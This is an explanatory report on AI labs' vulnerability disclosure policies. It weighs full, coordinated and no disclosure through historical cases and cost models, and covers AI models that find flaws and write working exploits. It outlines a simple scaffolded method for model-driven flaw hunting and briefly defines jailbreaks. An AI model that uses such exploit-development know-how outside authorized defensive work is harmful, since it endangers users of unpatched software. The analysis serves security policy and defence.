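# How Much AI Labs Should Publish About the Exploits Their Models Discover

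## What a vulnerability report contains and what can be held back

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what its owner did not allow. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting what one knows about such a mistake, first to people who can fix it and usually later to the public. Security researchers have argued about disclosure for decades because the same details can help people fix a program or break into it. Some favor publishing everything at once and others favor publishing nothing, but most now tell the maker privately first and publish later.

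The companies that build large AI models now find vulnerabilities too, using models that read source code, run programs and report flaws in bulk. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) alone had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. A few laboratories now decide what to publish about thousands of flaws, a decision that individual researchers used to make one flaw at a time.

### One flaw, from discovery to fix

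Suppose a program that is free to download displays photographs. A photo file can contain a caption, preceded by a number giving its length. The program reserves memory for 200 characters, reads the number, and copies that many characters into the reserved space. The programmer forgot to check that the number is 200 or less. Captions in ordinary photos are never longer than that, so the program works for years. But if a file has a larger number, the program copies past the end of the reserved space and overwrites whatever is stored next to it.

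This mistake is common enough in real programs to have its own entry, *CWE-130*, in MITRE's public catalogue of programming mistakes. The entry's examples include a PDF viewer in which an oversized length let attackers run their own commands, and Heartbleed, in which a false length made servers send back pieces of memory that could include private cryptographic keys. The fix is a routine check that the stated length matches the real one.

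Suppose an AI model searching the code finds that the check is missing. To test whether the problem is real, it makes a photo with a false length and opens it in the program, which crashes. That photo is a proof of concept, meaning any demonstration that a flaw is real, from an input that crashes a program to a complete attack. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or cause harm. Here, that would be a photo that runs an attacker's commands on the computer of whoever opens it.

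Turning a crash into a working exploit can be much harder than finding the flaw that causes it, and sometimes nobody manages it. Syed and Khan (2026) point out in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that a crash does not by itself establish that an attacker can run code. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The flaw crashes the program, but they thought it would be challenging to exploit. But when given flaws in part of the Firefox browser, the model produced working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to develop exploits than its ability to find flaws, and *Measuring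 LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives that ability as a main reason for restricting the model's release.

The lab sends its report to the program's maintainer, the person or group responsible for the software and its fixes (for a commercial product, the vendor). According to OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), such a report typically contains a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and where possible a proof of concept or steps to reproduce the problem. Anthropic (2026) keeps a fuller record of each finding, with fields for the project, the kind of flaw, the exact version and location of the code, severity ratings, technical details, reproduction steps and a digital fingerprint of the proof of concept. Neither company's list requires a working exploit.

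Until the maintainer has a fix, the flaw is a zero-day, though Carlini and colleagues use the term for previously unknown flaws, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates flaw reports, avoids it. The maintainer fixes the flaw by adding the missing check, a change called the patch, and releases a new version. The flaw then gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the entry must name an affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and point to a public source, but it does not need to include any kind of proof of concept.

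People who have not installed the new version are still exposed. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, describes this "patch gap" and an earlier "upstream patch gap", in which a component has a fix but the companies that build it into their products have not yet adopted the fix. If a phone maker includes the photo program in its gallery app, its customers wait through both gaps.

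### Eight levels of detail

The lab could publish a little or a lot at any point in this process. The table lists what it could disclose, roughly in order of how useful each item would be to an attacker.

| Level | In the photo program | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A count of flaws | "One flaw in free image software this month" | A sense of how much patching lies ahead | Next to nothing |
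| 2. Product and report date | "The photo program, reported March 3" | Warning of an update, and a date from which to time the maintainer | The name of a program worth searching |
| 3. Kind and severity | "Memory overwrite, high" | A reason to patch this one first | A narrower search, and a hint of the reward |
| 4. Place in the code | "The caption reader" | A way to check whether other products contain the same code, or to switch the feature off | Most of the search done |
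| 5. Cause | "No check on the caption's length" | A way to judge the patch and look for the same mistake elsewhere | Enough, for a skilled person, to rebuild the crashing photo |
| 6. An input that triggers a crash | The photo itself | A test of whether a machine is exposed and whether the patch works | A tool for crashing the program, and a start on an exploit |
| 7. A working exploit | A photo that runs commands | Proof of the worst case, and a realistic drill for detection systems | An attack that takes little skill |
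| 8. The method of discovery | The model, its instructions and the surrounding software | A way to search one's own code | A way to search everybody's code |

Those who report flaws don't have to release these details in order. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the date its deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Anthropic, by contrast, publishes the severity once it has sent a report, but withholds the project and the kind of flaw until the period for fixing is over.

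The difference is how much a product's name reveals. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists both Windows, a name that barely narrows a search, and a single Dolby audio decoder, which narrows it a lot. Searching has also become cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran their model a thousand times over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 and got several dozen findings. An attacker with a comparable model could pay for the same search of any small product on a public list. A product's name alone is therefore probably more useful to attackers now than when Willis announced the policy in July 2025.

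Publishing a flaw's severity mostly helps defenders, who have more patches waiting than they can install at once. The usual measure, CVSS, is a numerical score that can also be expressed as a rating such as low or critical, according to SecurityWeek. A model's own first rating seems fairly reliable. Outside experts who checked 198 of Anthropic's reports agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases. Saying nothing also has a downside. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with British, Dutch and Japanese counterparts, warns vendors against "silent fixes". Users are far less likely to install an update when the release notes do not mention that it closes a security hole.

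An explanation of the cause is harder to weigh because it can be used beyond the affected program. CISA tells vendors who fix one flaw to look for others of the same class, and attackers can use the same explanation to do so. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), a study that starts from published flaws and looks for similar ones in other projects, names as its main risk that someone could use the shared mechanism to attack projects that have no fix yet. The study published its method and totals but restricted the proofs of concept.

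That is a common place to draw the line. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes "limited disclosure" as holding back proof-of-concept code or other technical details to slow attackers while a fix reaches users. For the photo program, defenders can already use the crashing photo to test a machine and a patch. A working exploit adds little for them but greatly helps an attacker who could not have written one.

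The method of discovery should be judged separately from the details of any one flaw, because it affects every flaw it can find. Carlini and colleagues published their method but withheld details of the more than 99% of their flaws that had no patch. They first had the model rank the program's source files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to hold interesting bugs. They then put the program in a sealed-off environment and asked copies of the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability, with each copy starting from a different file. A final copy checked whether each report was real and important. This method is so simple that publishing it can't have revealed much. Others lacked the model, which Anthropic had made available only to selected partners, but the method becomes more useful to attackers as similarly capable models spread.

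### To whom, and when

CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* finds that disputes over disclosure tend to be about how much to say, whom to tell, and when. A lab can easily give different people different details at different times. The maintainer of the photo program needs the crashing photo on the first day. The phone maker needs to know soon that a serious fix is coming, and the public can do without the cause until most people have the patch. A lab that withholds a proof of concept from the public has normally already given it to someone else.

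Syed and Khan designed a system that keeps the decisions separate. A human approves an exact text for a specific set of recipients, and the approval ends on a set date or as soon as the text or the recipients change. On 675 test cases that they constructed, the system let through all 25 valid requests and stopped all 650 invalid ones. Without the check on recipients, it let through 25 invalid requests. These cases test only the system's logic, and nobody has yet tried it with real maintainers and deadlines.

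Governments and labs have set rules for different parts of disclosure. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), China's 2021 rules mostly cover who is told about a flaw and when. Vendors must report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix exists, or share them with any foreign organisation except the vendor. OpenAI keeps reports private by default and commits to no strict timetable, but reserves the right to inform government agencies or the public without the vendor's consent in some circumstances, such as when the vendor does not respond.

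Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets different dates for different levels of detail. For flaws that Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, the company aims to share details publicly after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a patch is out. It generally withholds full technical details until 30 days after the patch.

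### When the finder is an AI lab

An independent researcher who finds the flaw in the photo program can tailor a single report to the case, but a lab has many flaws waiting to be reported. Anthropic says human checking limits how many it can report, and it promises to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large batches. Most of the flaws it has reported still have no known patch. At that scale nobody can think hard about each flaw, so the default rule decides nearly every case, and any mistake in it affects thousands of reports. The labs have responded to the volume in opposite ways. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI left its timelines open-ended because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that would take longer to resolve, while Anthropic is shortening its 90-day deadline.

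The lab also supplies the tool, which gives it a commercial interest in the findings. OpenAI credits flaws to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", which names its AI security agent, so each public credit also advertises the product. The CVE Program allows such credits in a separate field but bans crediting people, organisations or tools in the description of the flaw. Supplying the tool also gives a lab power over what other finders can do with their results. Anthropic (2026) gave Apple, Microsoft and other large organisations early use of its model through Project Glasswing. These partners at first had to keep their findings inside the program, but Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026 to let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, within the norms of responsible disclosure.

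The same missing length check that endangers a program's users is also evidence of what the model can do. Carlini and colleagues tested their model on finding new flaws partly because it had nearly exhausted the existing benchmarks, and partly because a model may simply remember a known flaw from its training data, which it can't do with a flaw nobody had found. Users are safest if the details stay private until the patch has spread, but outsiders need them now to judge the lab's claims. Carlini and colleagues concede that leaving the details out makes some of their claims difficult to verify. The lab also has a reason to publicize its most alarming exploit, although defenders need that less than anything else in the report.

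### Flaws in the models themselves

So far this section has covered flaws that models find in other software, but models also have weaknesses of their own, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, gives several reasons why the photo program example fits these weaknesses badly. A model's behaviour is probabilistic, with no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. Most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see which version they are using and may be unable to reproduce a problem after a fix. One weakness can also affect models from several companies. For this reason, Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a separate process through which developers warn one another.

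This report covers flaws in the ordinary software that runs AI models, but not jailbreaks and similar attacks. A missing length check in a program that loads a model is the same mistake as one in a program that loads a photo, and it can get a CVE in the same way.

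## The case for publishing everything, publishing nothing or coordinating first

Anyone who finds a flaw and doesn't want to exploit it must decide whether to tell the vendor before anyone else and whether to tell the public at all. Under full disclosure, the finder immediately publishes all the details without telling the vendor first, whether or not a fix exists. Under non-disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw secret indefinitely, even from the vendor. Under coordinated disclosure, which its supporters used to call responsible disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes later.

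Anthropic and OpenAI both coordinate before publishing, but the two extremes, publishing everything and publishing nothing, still matter to them. A disclosure deadline works because the finder threatens to publish even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. And while a flaw waits in a lab's queue for a human to check it, the lab is publishing nothing about it.

### The quarrel over locks

The argument over publishing security flaws is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to the Great Exhibition in London and picked two of the most trusted locks in Britain. One, made by the Bramah firm, had sat in a shop window for decades with a prize of 200 guineas for anyone who could open it. Hobbs took about 51 hours, spread over 16 days. Some people thought it wrong to discuss the weaknesses of locks publicly. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853),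 which Charles Tomlinson edited from Hobbs's material, replied that honest owners needed the information, and that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than a book could teach them.

In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, started the same dispute again with *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks*. He showed that someone with an ordinary key to one door could make a key to every door in the building. Locksmiths complained that he had helped burglars. Some also said that the trade had known the method for years, although the people who bought the locks had not. But newspapers now described the method to burglars who hadn't known it, and building owners couldn't fix their locks with a software update. The paper probably helped future buyers more than people who already had such locks.

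### The case for full disclosure

Software security at first relied on secrecy. After 1988, people who found flaws reported them to CERT, now CERT/CC, which checked them, alerted the vendors and published the details only once a fix existed. Schneier (2001) recalled in *Crypto-Gram* that a vendor could therefore delay publication by delaying the fix. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who spoke up. Frustrated researchers began posting full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq.

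Schneier, a cryptographer, was answering Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Culp had blamed researchers for five recent computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. All five exploited flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code and file names. According to The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it.

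Schneier pictured the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. It rises as more people learn of the flaw, and jumps when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it. It falls after a patch comes out, but never to zero, because many people don't install patches. He called the area under the curve the window of exposure, and everyone wants to keep it small. Publishing early makes the curve higher but can also make it fall sooner. Supporters of full disclosure think that publishing early usually makes the total area smaller.

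Attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy hides it only from their victims. Schneier wrote that attackers had sometimes known of flaws for months or years before the vendor did. But if the finder is the first to discover the flaw, publishing reveals it to attackers. This argument for publishing is stronger if different people often find the same flaw, but estimates of how often that happens vary widely.

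Full disclosure also puts pressure on vendors. Schneier thought that a vendor would deny a vague report and call a detailed one theoretical until someone published working code. His example was Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's video encryption system but withheld it for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical, and customers had no way to tell who was right. However, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 paper by Rescorla, found no good data that embarrassment makes vendors write safer software, and some anecdotes that it doesn't. Even if embarrassment moves a company like Microsoft, it doesn't give a volunteer maintainer more time to work through a hundred reports from an AI model.

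Users, too, can protect themselves only if someone tells them about the danger. Culp answered that they need to know about the remedy, not how the attack works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. That is a good answer once a remedy exists, but before then users of the photo program can still stop opening strangers' photos or turn off the caption reader. To do that they need the product's name and perhaps the faulty feature, but not the photo that crashes the program.

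Finally, publishing lets other people check the finding and learn from it. Schneier called demonstration code the only way to verify that a patch works, and credited open publication with much of the progress in security research. Ariel Waissbein similarly argued to Rescorla on a cryptography mailing list that the benefit comes when the field learns from its mistakes and finds general solutions. Rescorla largely accepted this for new kinds of flaw, but his argument was about routine examples of known kinds. A missing length check is about as routine as a flaw can be, and the thousandth one a model finds will teach researchers very little. Checking a patch is useful every time, but a few people can do it in private.

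Schneier and Culp were closer than they sounded. Schneier wanted to give vendors a few weeks' notice and opposed distributing easy-to-use exploits. He also opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control. Culp wanted researchers to publish the affected products, the possible damage and the remedy once a patch was ready. They still disagreed about demonstration code and about whether the finder or the vendor should set the date, and AI labs have yet to settle either question.

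### The case for keeping quiet

Culp never suggested hiding flaws from vendors, but Rescorla, a security engineer, asked whether finding and reporting flaws did any good at all. He published a journal version of his paper in 2005.

The case for silence rests on the idea that most attackers use what others publish. The worms Culp described fit this, and *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* later found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. Bejtlich, in *Security community tools help intruders*, argues that published attack tools save adversaries research and raise defenders' costs. But silence does not stop attackers who have found flaws of their own. Arnold Reinhold, in an exchange with Rescorla, distinguished show-offs and petty criminals from organised criminals and hostile governments, who were probably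 saving up such flaws.

Slow patching also counts in favour of silence. The worms Culp described used flaws for which patches had been available for up to a year, but few people had installed them. If users won't install a fix, announcing the flaw mainly helps attackers. This argument is weaker now that browsers and phones often update themselves. Rescorla himself expected automatic patching to make disclosure look better. The argument is still strong for factory equipment, hospital devices and cheap routers.

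The remaining premise is that removing one flaw barely reduces the number left for attackers to find. Rescorla turned it into a calculation. Let *B* be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, even with a patch available. Let *A* be the extra cost if a criminal finds the flaw first and uses it secretly for a while, and let *p* be the chance that this happens. Disclosure costs *B* for certain. Silence costs *A* + *B* if a criminal finds the flaw, and nothing otherwise. Disclosure is therefore cheaper only if

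*p* × (*A* + *B*) > *B*.

Suppose attacks on the photo program would cost its users $10 million after publication, and secret attacks before publication would add $1 million. Staying silent is then cheaper unless the chance that a criminal finds the flaw is above about 91% (10/11). If the secret attacks cost as much as the public ones, the threshold falls to 50%.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla asked whether the supply of flaws was running out. A second person has a fair chance of finding the same flaw only if a release contains a limited number of them, in which case people should find fewer each year. Using a US government database, he counted the flaws found in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 as each release aged. None showed a statistically reliable decline. He then pooled all his data in a way he knew would exaggerate any decline. The resulting curve implies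 that people find half of all flaws in a little under three years.

Even with that faster estimate, Rescorla's calculation did not support disclosure. If someone eventually finds every flaw, *p* is 1 and disclosure is better under the formula, but silence still postpones the harm. Economists give later costs less weight than present ones, typically by 3% to 12% a year. Rescorla calculated that at 3%, disclosure is worthwhile only if secret attacks would add more than 12% to the total cost. At 12%, they would have to add about 52%. He thought both unlikely, since secrets among criminals tended to leak within about a month. In the photo example, secret attacks add 10%, just under the 12% needed at the lower rate, so silence is slightly better.

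The calculation leaves out any pressure on vendors to write better software. It also assumes that people find flaws in random order. Simon (2004) disagreed in a mailing-list thread, saying that in his long experience the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. If he is right, *p* is higher than the overall supply of flaws suggests, at least for flaws that are easy to find.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested the claim about supply with better data. It studied OpenBSD because the developers cared about security and recorded every change to the code, which made it possible to work out when each flaw was introduced. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.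 A fitted model suggested that people had found about two-thirds of them by the end. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both programs became less vulnerable with age.

So the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks in well-maintained programs. That rules out the version of the argument in which silence is always better, but not Rescorla's other version, in which the supply shrinks slowly. Half of the old flaws reported in OpenBSD took at least 2.6 years to come to light, which is close to his estimate for that case. On his assumptions, silence can still be the less harmful choice.

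Neither study could measure how hard people had been looking, so fewer reports might mean either that fewer flaws remained or that people had lost interest. A lab that searches with a model, by contrast, knows how many searches it ran and what they cost. After OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed the flaws found in the thousand runs by Carlini and colleagues, the lab could repeat those runs and count what turned up.

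AI also weakens the argument that fixing one flaw makes no difference. Rescorla was considering a single researcher with a single finding. A lab that reports thousands of flaws may remove a large share of those a similar model could find, even if it barely reduces the total number. Those are also the flaws that an attacker with such a model would probably find first.

### How coordination became the default

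In 2000, while Schneier and Culp argued, a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, a disclosure procedure that gave a maintainer five working days to answer a report. Under the policy, the finder should publish if the maintainer didn't answer. A maintainer who answered and kept the finder informed could get more time.

In November 2001 Microsoft announced plans for a more formal, standard way to report and handle flaws, which drew plenty of criticism and a fair amount of praise, according to eWeek's *Microsofts Grand Security Plan* (2001). A few months later Steve Christey of MITRE and the researcher Chris Wysopal submitted a draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2002), to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Under the draft, vendors were to acknowledge reports promptly and work towards a fix within about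 a month. Finders were to withhold the most dangerous details for a while after the fix, much as Anthropic now does for 30 days. The task force decided that the subject was outside its scope, and a group of companies took up the work. In 2010 Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated", because the old word implied that anyone who handled disclosure differently was irresponsible.

Coordination assumes that a vendor who hears of a flaw privately will fix it. In CERT's early years many didn't, which is why most policies now have deadlines. The finder must also be able to report safely. *Above the Parapets*, a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas, documents how overbroad anti-hacking laws still discourage good-faith research. This legal risk matters less for a large AI lab, because it has lawyers, and vendors have reason to stay on good terms with it.

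Coordination also requires keeping the flaw secret until the fix is out, and each additional person who knows about it makes a leak more likely. Schneier complained that CERT gave vendors 45 days while telling paying subscribers at once, and he thought any group of insiders created its own problems. If attackers are already using the flaw, the embargo protects them too, because users who could switch off the affected feature don't know they should.

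Coordination avoids the usual objection to full disclosure, since a fix normally exists by the time attackers read the details. But Rescorla's objection was to coordinated disclosure itself, because his calculation assumed that the patch and the announcement came out together. The best reply is to reduce *B* by getting patches installed faster and withholding the details until they are installed. Rescorla also allowed that a vendor might fix flaws without announcing them, but doubted that this could work for open-source software, where anyone can read the change. Most of the flaws that AI labs have made public commitments about are in open-source software.

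### When secrecy helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the White House, tried to explain why both sides seemed right. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Swire argues that whether disclosure helps security depends on how much it helps attackers and defenders. The table gives his four cases, with examples from the photo program.

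| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | *Public domain*: general advice to check lengths. Publishing changes little. | *Open source*: the news that a serious flaw has a patch. Publish. |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | *Military*: a working exploit, to anyone outside the repair. Keep it secret. | *Information sharing*: the crashing photo before a patch exists. Give it to those who can use it for defence. |

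The same information can move from one box to another. Once nearly everyone has the patch, the photo that causes the crash is little use to attackers, but researchers can still learn from it. Until then, a lab needs a way to tell the maintainer without telling everyone else. Swire thought public disclosure did the most good when a system has many outside users and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order them to install a defence. Open-source software often fits that description.

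*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explained the soldiers' preference for secrecy with the example of a pit covered in leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but if he gets out, he can avoid it the next time and tell his friends where it is. Secrecy therefore loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learned. Anyone can buy a copy of a popular program and attack it at home as often as they like, and AI models further reduce the effort each attempt takes. Secrecy is more useful for software that runs only on a company's own servers, since the company can notice repeated attempts and stop them.

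Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* argued that Swire had slightly missed the programmers' point. It pointed out that cryptographers also keep secrets but choose them carefully. They rely on a secret key rather than a secret design because a key is easier to replace. By that standard, an unpatched flaw is a bad secret to depend on, because if it leaks, the vendor has to repair every copy of the program.

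Swire had also written that the open-source view assumes attackers already know everything relevant. Adam Shostack doubted this on the Shostack + Friends Blog and described separate public, restricted and underground markets for information. If he is right, a flaw can be already known in one market and unknown in another, so publishing it can still help some attackers.

The model also applies to methods of finding software flaws, but the usual conclusion about disclosing the flaws themselves may not. According to *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, people debating whether to publish AI research had borrowed conclusions from the dispute over software flaws, where disclosure often favours defence. This is partly because a maintainer can patch a flaw, which isn't possible with a published search method. Defenders can still use the method too.

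### Slammer

Early on January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer began to spread through Microsoft's database program, SQL Server. It reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. Its traffic disrupted cash machines, airline bookings and an emergency call centre, although the worm did not delete files.

The British researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft, which released a patch in July 2002. About a week later, he presented demonstration code at the Black Hat security conference. After the attack, he recognised parts of that code in the worm and publicly questioned whether publishing it had been worthwhile. But he also thought the worm's author was skilled enough to have written the worm without his code, which had saved only a little time.

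Slammer, which critics of full disclosure often cite, is evidence about publishing demonstration code after a patch, because Litchfield had coordinated with the vendor. It shows that a worm's author will reuse such code, but not that there would have been no worm without it. A 30-day delay after the patch wouldn't have helped much, since it would have ended in August, five months before the attack. Litchfield would have had to hold the code back for half a year or permanently to keep it from the worm's author.

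By then the patch had been available to every owner of the program for six months. Some had found it awkward to install, and others didn't know they had the program, because it came inside other products. They needed a clear list of those products far more than an account of how the flaw worked.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue is the usual example in arguments against secrecy. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing and let an attacker take over a machine across a network without the user doing anything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Then someone obtained a collection of the agency's tools, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising them. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

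On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry worm used the EternalBlue exploit to spread software that locked people's files and demanded payment, although a patch had been available for 59 days. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England. Another destructive attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit in late June, when many machines were still unpatched despite worldwide news coverage of WannaCry.

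If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, WannaCry would probably have reached far fewer machines, because a 2012 patch would have had years to spread and Microsoft would have built the fix into later versions of Windows. But attackers might have studied that patch and attacked people who were slow to install it, as others had done before. We can't tell from this case how much harm those attacks would have done, so we can't be sure the NSA should have told Microsoft earlier.

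It also differs from the silence Rescorla had in mind. His finder does nothing with the flaw, whereas the NSA built a reliable exploit, used it for years and kept it where someone could steal it. His *p* covers only the chance that someone else finds the flaw. For a finder who stores flaws, it must also include the chance of theft, which grows with the size of the store and the number of people who have access. An AI lab that holds thousands of unpatched flaws, some with working exploits, runs the same risk even if it never attacks anyone. It can reduce that risk by deleting exploits it no longer needs and reporting flaws soon after checking them.

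### How the US government decides

The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or get it repaired. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The procedure dates from about 2010, and the White House published its current charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public and the vendor submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest. Their representatives discuss the flaw and vote if they can't agree. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the intelligence or police work the flaw makes possible, and ask whether another method would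 do. They also consider the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If they decide to keep the flaw secret, they review the decision every year.

These are mostly Rescorla's questions, with the large addition that the government gains something from keeping the flaw secret. Under the charter, agencies that want to use flaws also help judge the danger of doing so. The charter states that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, but outsiders can't check how often the government acts on that.

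In fiscal year 2023, the first year with official figures, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the ODNI, which oversees US intelligence agencies. Of these, 29 were new that year and 10 were flaws the government had earlier decided to keep secret. It didn't know how many of the 39 had since been patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the number of flaws submitted for review and the number kept out of review through loopholes appear only in a classified report to Congress. The public therefore can't tell whether 39 is nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction.

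The ten reversals are more informative because they show that the annual review changes some decisions. They also mean that users of those products went without a fix for at least part of a year while the government knew about the flaw.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports that faster discovery by AI could leave government hackers with fewer flaws to use. If a public model can find a flaw that an agency is keeping secret, the agency may soon lose the use of it and an enemy may gain it. Both are reasons to disclose earlier. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that the government's disclosure process, which he helped to run as White House cybersecurity coordinator, must change because AI will find so many flaws. Committees from several agencies can discuss a few dozen flaws a year one at a time, but not the thousands that a single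 AI lab now reports.

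## What happens to attacks after a flaw is published

Rescorla's case for silence depended on *B*, the damage from attacks that follow publication, but in 2004 nobody had measured it well. Researchers have since counted attacks on decoy computers, in antivirus records and on company networks, and generally found that attacks became more common, or came sooner, after publication. It is harder to tell how many of those attacks would have happened without publication.

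### Most flaws are never exploited

More than 100,000 new flaws entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, credited most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) gives a higher figure. It covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 through 2020 and reports attacks on 3.7% of them. The two companies use different sources, and attackers have had little time to exploit a flaw published last month, so the lower recent figure doesn't show that they have lost interest.

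Even when attackers exploit a flaw, they usually reach few organisations. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) followed 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited. For three quarters of them, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected an attack. Only about 6% reached one organisation in a hundred.

So for most flaws, *B* is close to zero. If the 1.4% rate applied to the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by early November, attackers would use about 71 of them. The true number could be very different, because those flaws are all in open-source projects and attackers prefer some products to others. The lab can't know in advance which flaws attackers will use, so it needs a rule that works for those and for the rest. If the number of flaws doubles while the share stays at 1.4%, attackers will use twice as many.

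### Decoy computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, began with what an attacker stands to gain. Suppose someone makes *k* attempts at a cost of *c* each, after paying a one-off cost *C* to write or obtain an exploit. A fraction *n* of the targets have the faulty program, a fraction *θ* of those have already installed the patch, and each success is worth *ρ*. Attacking pays if

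*k* × (*ρ* × *n* × (1 − *θ*) − *c*) > *C*.

In the photo program example, with invented numbers, an attacker emails a million malicious photos at a tenth of a cent each. One recipient in a hundred uses the program, and each computer taken over is worth 50 cents. If no one has installed the patch, the attacker earns $5,000 and spends $1,000 on email. If the exploit costs $3,000 to write, the attack is profitable only until 20% of users have the patch. If someone has published a working exploit, the attacker avoids that $3,000, and the attack is profitable until 80% of users have the patch.

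Publication immediately lowers *C* and tells more attackers about the flaw, while *θ* rises slowly as people install the patch. The model doesn't predict whether attacks will go up or down over time, so the researchers looked at data.

The researchers used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so nearly any traffic reaching them was suspicious. They compared nine weeks of traffic between November 2002 and December 2003 with known attack patterns for 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some of these flaws were secret in the earlier weeks and became public later. The researchers measured how attacks on those flaws changed when they became public, then subtracted the change over the same period for flaws that stayed secret.

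In this comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks a day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by about 0.48 a day, and announcing a flaw and its patch together added about 0.25 a day. The first attack came after 16 days on average when the flaw was published with a patch, and after 40 days when it was published without one. Arora and colleagues concluded that attackers were learning from the patches. AI models can now learn from patches too.

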